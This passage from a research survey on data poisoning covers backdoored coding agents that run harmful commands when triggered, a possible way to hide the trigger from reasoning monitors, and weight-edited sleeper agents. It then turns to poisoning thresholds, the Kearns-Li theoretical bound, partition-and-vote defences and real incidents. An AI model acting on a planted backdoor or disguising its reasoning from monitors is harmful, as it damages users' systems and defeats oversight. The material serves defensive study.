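This first stage planted the backdoor but made the model worse at programming, which might deter users. The attacker therefore added a stage of reinforcement learning that rewarded the model for solving ordinary coding tasks, which restored the lost skill without removing the backdoor. Syros and colleagues tested two models, three coding tools and three harmful actions, and the attack succeeded up to 96.2% of the time. Some poisoned models scored higher on standard tests than the clean ones, so a user who picks the model with the best score might pick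 a poisoned one.

The researchers found coding agents harder to poison than chat models because of the extra stage. They also found that the attack almost never worked unless the model's written reasoning acknowledged the trigger before the model ran the command. A monitor that reads the agent's reasoning might therefore detect the attack, though an attacker could try to disguise the acknowledgement as a normal technical thought.

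The 96.2% result is for checkpoints, where the attacker controls the whole tuning process, so it can't be used to estimate how often a poisoned dataset would work. When an attacker only publishes a dataset, the developer who downloads it decides how much other data to mix in, how to train on it and whether to use reinforcement learning afterwards. Without reinforcement learning, the drop in programming skill might reveal the poisoning. Many developers do use it for coding agents, however, and it might reverse that drop, which would help the attacker.

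Testing a downloaded model is unlikely to reveal the backdoor, because only the attacker knows the trigger. Further training may not remove it either. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (February 2026) cites earlier Anthropic work in which several kinds of safety training failed to remove a backdoor.

Inspecting the weights may work better for some attacks. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) describes a backdoor that an attacker creates by editing fewer than ten neurons in a finished model, without poisoning any data. AI agents could detect this tampering because the edited weights looked abnormal. Poisoned training usually spreads small changes over many weights, so the same inspection might not find it.

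A developer can also limit the damage without finding the backdoor. Hu and colleagues' agents and some of those in *Kerkoporta* downloaded a script from an unfamiliar address and ran it. This does much less harm if the software around the model blocks such downloads, or runs the agent in an isolated environment with no passwords or private files. These restrictions can be inconvenient, because programmers often want an agent to install new software for them. The user would also still need a backup, because another harmful action in *Kerkoporta* was to delete the user's project, and an agent that can edit a project can usually delete it.

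## What the cases share, where they differ, and which defences carry over

In all eight cases, outsiders can add material to something a system relies on but usually can't edit what other people wrote. The cases otherwise differ a lot. The amounts in this table come from particular experiments and incidents and are not the minimum needed for an attack.

| Case | Who can write | Who assigns the label | How much poison | How soon it works | How to undo it | Evidence |
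|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam filters | Anyone who sends mail | The recipient; on webmail, also the attacker | 1% of messages | After the next retraining | Remove the messages and retrain | Experiments; real voting campaigns |
| Intrusion detectors | Anyone who sends traffic | The detector, which treats unflagged traffic as normal | 5.5–15.2% of web requests | Gradually, over many updates | Restore an earlier model | Experiments |
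| Microsoft's antivirus automation | Anyone who uploads files | Antivirus engines | Hundreds of files | About a day | Withdraw the signatures | Incident |
| Malware classifiers | Anyone who uploads files | Antivirus engines | 5 files against one app; 6,000 (1%) for a backdoor | After the next retraining | Remove the files and retrain | Experiments |
| Operations agents | Any visitor to a website | Nobody | A burst of faulty requests | During the same investigation | Delete the text and reverse the repair | Experiments |
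| Agents' memories | Authors of what the agent reads; other users if they share the memory | Nobody | One instruction, or 15 questions | When the agent next retrieves the entry | Delete the entry and its copies | Experiments; real attempts, effect unknown |
| Chatbot feedback | Any user | The voter | 200 votes among 2,000 examples | After the next model update | Restore an earlier model | Experiments |
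| Models trained on web text | Anyone who publishes a page | Nobody | 250 documents | After the next pretraining run | Retrain or return to an earlier model | Experiments; real campaigns, effect on weights unproven |

Poisoned data that takes effect quickly can usually be removed quickly, unless the system has already acted on it. Systems that learn quickly therefore depend more on limits on their actions, while those that learn slowly depend more on checks of what they learn.

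The label column doesn't show one difference between chatbots and models trained on web text. A language model learns to continue text, so someone who writes a web page can supply both the question and the reply, and needs no vote. A chatbot user controls only the vote, which may be one reason false votes had so little effect on the facts a chatbot stated freely.

Most of the attacks also work best where there is little honest data. The easy targets were rare surnames, patients with no earlier records and triggers that nobody else writes. A defender can hold billions of honest items and still have almost none about the target. Published success rates can hide this, because evaluations of targeted poisoning usually average over randomly selected targets. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) question this practice in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*. A real attacker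 may need one particular target, which could be much harder or easier to attack than the average.

### Why shares and counts mislead

How language models compare with spam filters depends on the unit used to measure poisoning. By the poisoning rates in the table, language models look thousands of times easier to poison.

| | Dictionary attack on a spam filter | Gibberish backdoor in a 13-billion-parameter model |
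|---|---|---|
| Poisoned items | 101 | 250 |
| Poisoned tokens | About 9 million | 420,000 |
| Poisoned share of all tokens | About 75% | 0.00016% |

The spammer sent fewer items but more than 20 times as much text. The shares differ so much mainly because the filter learned from 10,000 emails and the language model from 260 billion tokens. The figure for web requests is instead a rate that the attacker has to keep up while legitimate traffic pulls the detector back, so converting it into a number of items requires knowing how much traffic the site gets.

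The attackers' goals also differ. An attacker who wants to make a system worse in general has to outweigh honest data on many kinds of input, and so needs more poison when there is more honest data. An attacker planting a narrow backdoor only has to outweigh the honest data that contains the trigger, and there may be none. As a rough rule, broad damage depends on the share of the data that is poisoned, and narrow damage depends on the number of poisoned examples.

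*SilentCall* (2026) supports the second half of this rule for coding and other tool-using agents. The researchers fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model 161 times, with 25 to 3,181 poisoned examples and 795 to 3,181 ordinary ones, to plant a backdoor that made hidden tool calls. They counted the backdoor as installed if it worked at least 90% of the time. It was never installed with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when those made up 49% of the data, and it became common from about 1,000. Near that boundary, success depended on the random seed used in training.

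The amount of ordinary data varied only fourfold in these runs, so they provide less evidence about dilution than Souly and colleagues' experiments, where it varied more than twentyfold. They also show that an attacker can use too much poison. The ordinary examples train the model to behave normally without the trigger, and if the poisoned examples outnumber them, the model may misbehave all the time and reveal the attack.

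The number of poisoned examples an attack needs depends on the backdoor and on how the examples are spread through training. The hidden tool calls needed several times as many examples as the gibberish attack. When Souly and colleagues packed many poisoned examples into the same training batch, the attack needed more of them in total. They suspect that success depends on how many separate updates include poisoned examples.

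The wording of the trigger can matter even more. With 0.1% of the tokens poisoned, Hu and colleagues' file-path trigger worked on 93% of tasks, but a rare string worked on only 20% to 24% in a single training run, measured after the later stages of training. Both figures are for 32 tries per task.

### A limit on what any learner can guarantee

In *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, Kearns and Li proved the limit on hostile data mentioned in the introduction. No learner can guarantee an error below ε if an adversary controls at least ε/(1 + ε) of the examples. For a 10% error, the limit is about 9.1% of the data.

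The proof constructs two situations that produce the same training data. Suppose a filter has to choose between two rules. Under rule A, a certain newsletter is spam and a certain wine club's mail is good. Under rule B, the newsletter is good and the wine club's mail is spam. The rules agree on everything else. Under either rule, the disputed spam makes up a share ε of all spam, and the disputed good mail makes up a share ε of all good mail.

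The adversary controls a share β of the spam examples and the same share of the good ones. If rule A is true, the adversary adds wine-club mail labelled as spam and newsletters labelled as good. If rule B is true, the adversary does the reverse. The spam examples then contain:

| True rule | Share that is newsletters | Share that is wine-club mail |
|---|---|---|
| A | (1 − β)ε | β |
| B | β | (1 − β)ε |

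The two rows are identical when β = (1 − β)ε, or β = ε/(1 + ε), and the good examples match at the same point. The learner then can't distinguish the two rules, and if it picks the wrong one, it misclassifies a share ε of the spam and of the good mail. Collecting more data doesn't help, because the adversary's share stays the same. An adversary with a larger share can achieve the same result by behaving honestly some of the time.

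The result holds under these conditions:

- The learner can use any method, any amount of data and any amount of computing power.
- The adversary knows the true rule, how the honest data is distributed and the learner's current state, and can choose both the items and their labels.
- The possible rules include two that disagree in both directions, as A and B do, and that also agree on at least one item of each kind.
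- The learner's guarantee has to hold for every distribution of honest data, including the most awkward one.

The last condition makes this a worst case. A filter might do better on real mail, where the disputed messages could be much rarer. But the limit isn't wildly pessimistic. Kearns and Li also show that, for a finite set of possible rules, a learner can succeed when the adversary's share is below ε/4, by searching for the rule that disagrees with the fewest examples. The search may take impractically long. Closer to the limit, the learner also needs more data. According to *Noise-tolerant Learning Near the Information-theoretic Bound*, the number of examples needed grows at least in proportion to

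ε/Δ² + d/Δ

where Δ is how far the adversary's share lies below the limit and d measures how complex the set of rules is. Halving the gap quadruples the first term.

Random mistakes do far less harm than deliberate ones. For some kinds of rules, a learner can tolerate any rate of random mislabelling below one half. So if a company's model works well even though its annotators are wrong 10% of the time, the company has still learned little about what an attacker who controls 10% of the labels could do.

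Learners that see only one kind of example tolerate less poisoning. Suppose a learner must find a rule that requires several conditions to hold at once, chosen from n yes-or-no features, and sees only items that satisfy the rule. The share of poisoned examples it can tolerate is then below ε/(n − 1), where ε is the target error. With 21 features and a target error of 1%, that limit is 0.05%. A firewall that learns permitted characters from traffic it presumes to be normal is in roughly this position, which may help explain why a few requests were enough to ruin its rules.

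Shares below the limit are not necessarily safe. The theorem is about a learner's overall error on its normal inputs, and a backdoor adds almost nothing to that error because honest inputs almost never contain the trigger. A model can meet the 1% target and still do whatever the attacker wants when the trigger appears.

### Splitting the data and taking a vote

Some defences come with a guarantee against small numbers of poisoned items. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) splits the training data into slices that don't overlap, trains a separate model on each and combines their predictions by vote. An item's slice depends only on its content, so adding poisoned items doesn't move other items to different slices, and each poisoned item affects only one model.

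Suppose 1,000 models vote on whether a file is malware, and "harmless" wins by 600 to 400. In the worst case, one poisoned item turns one model completely, which takes a vote from the winner and gives it to the loser. The lead of 200 shrinks by two. After 99 poisoned items the vote is 501 to 499, and after 100 it is tied. The general formula for the number of added or removed items that can't change the result is

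⌊(n₁ − n₂ − t) / 2⌋

where n₁ and n₂ are the votes for the winner and the runner-up, t is 1 if a tie would go to the runner-up and 0 if it wouldn't, and the brackets mean rounding down. Here the answer is 99 or 100, depending on the tie rule. Altering an existing item counts as two changes, a removal and an addition, because the new version may land in a different slice.

The defender doesn't need to know which items are poisoned or what the attacker wants. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out that the guarantee also covers backdoors, provided the trigger wouldn't fool models trained without the poison. Five false copies of TikTok could change at most five votes. A guarantee that holds for up to 99 poisoned files doesn't cover a backdoor that uses 6,000, although the vote might still help in practice.

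Splitting the data lowers accuracy, because each model learns from less of it. Levine and Feizi split 60,000 handwritten digits into 1,200 slices and still classified 96% of the test images correctly. For half the test images, the guarantee covered at least 448 items. Small colour photographs are harder to learn. With 50 slices, accuracy was 70% and the corresponding guarantee was only nine items. With 1,000 slices, accuracy fell to 45%, so the method couldn't guarantee a correct answer for even half the images.

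Their version for attackers who can only change labels does much better, because every model can still train on all the images without their labels. With 1,000 slices, it classified 89% of the photographs correctly, and its classification of the median image withstood 392 false labels. But it doesn't cover attackers who add new items, as most of those in these cases do.

Splitting the training data among many models and having them vote is impractical for pretraining. If a developer split 260 billion tokens into 1,000 slices, each slice would hold 260 million, enough for a model of 13 million parameters at 20 tokens per parameter. That is a thousandth the size of the largest model Souly and colleagues trained. The developer would also have to run all 1,000 models to produce each word of an answer. A cleverer defence may not avoid the problem. If the conjecture in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on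 Data Poisoning* (2022) is right, splitting and voting with the most data-efficient learner is already within a constant factor of the best possible protection.

Researchers have made progress on fine-tuning, which needs far less data. Text is hard to vote on because one changed word affects every word after it, and harmless differences in phrasing can split the vote. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) therefore separates the guarantee that no word of the answer will change from the guarantee that a particular harmful answer won't appear. The second is often easier to give because an attacker has to gather votes for one specific answer.

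Researchers split 50,000 examples of agents choosing tools into 500 slices and fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter model on each to form an ensemble. For the median request, an attacker would have to poison at least 249 examples (0.5%) to make the ensemble choose a different valid tool call. The ensemble chose the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model before fine-tuning. The guarantee applies even when the ensemble's choice is wrong.

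Running the 500 models one after another on a single graphics processor took 150 seconds per answer instead of 0.3. Running them in parallel would restore the speed but would need far more hardware. Fine-tuning only the last three layers made answers six times faster but reduced the median guarantee to 163 examples and accuracy to 54%.

A smaller ensemble worked better in practice than its guarantee suggests. Ghitu and Wicker poisoned 10% of a preference dataset to plant backdoors about subjects such as Tesla and Starbucks. The attack succeeded up to 49% of the time against a single model and less than 6% against 20 models voting. A company could use a vote of this size for high-stakes decisions, such as payments, and a single model for the rest. But all the models start from the same pretrained one, so they all inherit any poison already in its weights.

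### Which defences carry over

Caps on each contributor make sense wherever a system can tell contributors apart, but how well they work depends on the price of an extra account. An attack that needs n items costs about np/c if each account costs p and can supply at most c items. At an invented price of $2 per account, the 200 votes in the chatbot experiment would cost $40 with a cap of ten votes per account, and a million files would cost $20,000 with a cap of 100. Caps therefore protect better against broad attacks on large systems than against narrow ones that need only a few hundred items.

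Defenders can raise p by making fake accounts harder to create and keep. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) describes how Facebook does this for spam posts. Its system looks for signs of automation, then for fake or stolen accounts, then for unusual behaviour, and finally judges the content. The layers share information, so a slightly suspicious account may be allowed fewer posts. The same checks would strengthen a cap on votes or uploads. They would help less with web text, because a person can own many domains and a single domain such as Wikipedia has many authors.

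Fixed test sets carry over to every system that gets a new model, but they miss an unknown trigger because a backdoored model behaves normally on every input without it. If the trigger is a string of eight lowercase letters, there are about 209 billion possibilities, and a test of a million random strings has about a one in 200,000 chance of including the right one. An ordinary phrase would be easier to find, but it would also be more likely to set off the backdoor by accident.

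Provenance is probably the most widely useful defence, because others rely on it. A cap requires knowing who supplied each item, and removing an attacker's data requires knowing which items came from that attacker. Cinà and colleagues recommend audit trails for this reason. But a record of an item's origin doesn't show that the item is true, and the record is only as detailed as the collection process. If a crawler saves a page as one document, the record doesn't separate the site owner's text from a stranger's comments.

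Waiting before learning from new data helps if better information will arrive in the meantime. For example, Wikipedia's editors fix vandalism, antivirus companies correct their verdicts, and a network's owner finds out which alarms were false. Waiting doesn't help against a well-made clean-label file, which will look just as harmless a month later, and it leaves the system out of date. An operations agent can't wait during an outage, but it can delay saving its diagnosis permanently.

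Operators of any system that learns should keep earlier versions of it, since restoring one is often the quickest repair. Rollback has the same drawbacks for a model as for an agent's memory. The defender must also clean the training data, or the next retraining will bring the poison back. If a backdoor went unnoticed for a long time, every saved version may contain it.

### What attackers have actually done

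Apruzzese and colleagues argue that research on attacking machine learning has drifted away from what attackers do. Of 88 papers at leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021, only 20% tested a real system, and 27% didn't mention cost. In one case study, the researchers selected 100 phishing pages that had confused a commercial detector and might have come from a sophisticated attack. They found mostly crude tricks, such as blurred or cropped logos.

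That study was about evasion, so it is only indirect evidence about poisoning, but the real poisoning attempts fit the pattern. Spammers pressed "not spam", companies put prompts in summary buttons, and volunteers posted a joke. The 2013 attacker understood Microsoft's automation very well but didn't need mathematical optimisation. *Towards More Practical Threat Models* (2023), a survey of 271 practitioners, similarly found that attackers in research often have more information than they would in practice.

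Confirmed cases are scarce. Grosse et al. (2024), in *When Your AI Becomes a Target*, collected only 32 AI security incidents of all kinds, many of which ordinary security practice could have prevented. Hershkovitz (2026), in *Data Poisoning Primer*, a report for an Israeli security institute, calls poisoning "no longer a hypothetical vulnerability" and presents four prominent real-world cases. One was a research study on doses of the drug warfarin. Another, the 2023 attacks on Wikipedia and the LAION image dataset, appears to be the work of Carlini and colleagues, who changed nothing on Wikipedia. The other two are Tay and the Pravda network, and no one has shown that an attacker changed a model's weights in either case.

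Public reports miss some attacks. *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022), a survey of 139 practitioners, found that both evasion and poisoning occur in practice, including in incidents that never reached the media. Some attacks are also much easier to notice than others. Customers complain when their printer software stops working, so a lack of reports is fairly good evidence that large availability attacks are rare. It is much weaker evidence that backdoors are rare, because attackers design them to go unnoticed until the trigger appears.

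The resources an attack requires may explain part of the gap. Apruzzese and colleagues point out that attackers choose the least demanding method that works, and evasion often works without weeks of preparation. They also stress that human time and expertise are a large part of what an attack requires. AI coding agents have made this expertise easier to obtain since 2022, so defenders shouldn't assume that attackers will keep to simple methods.
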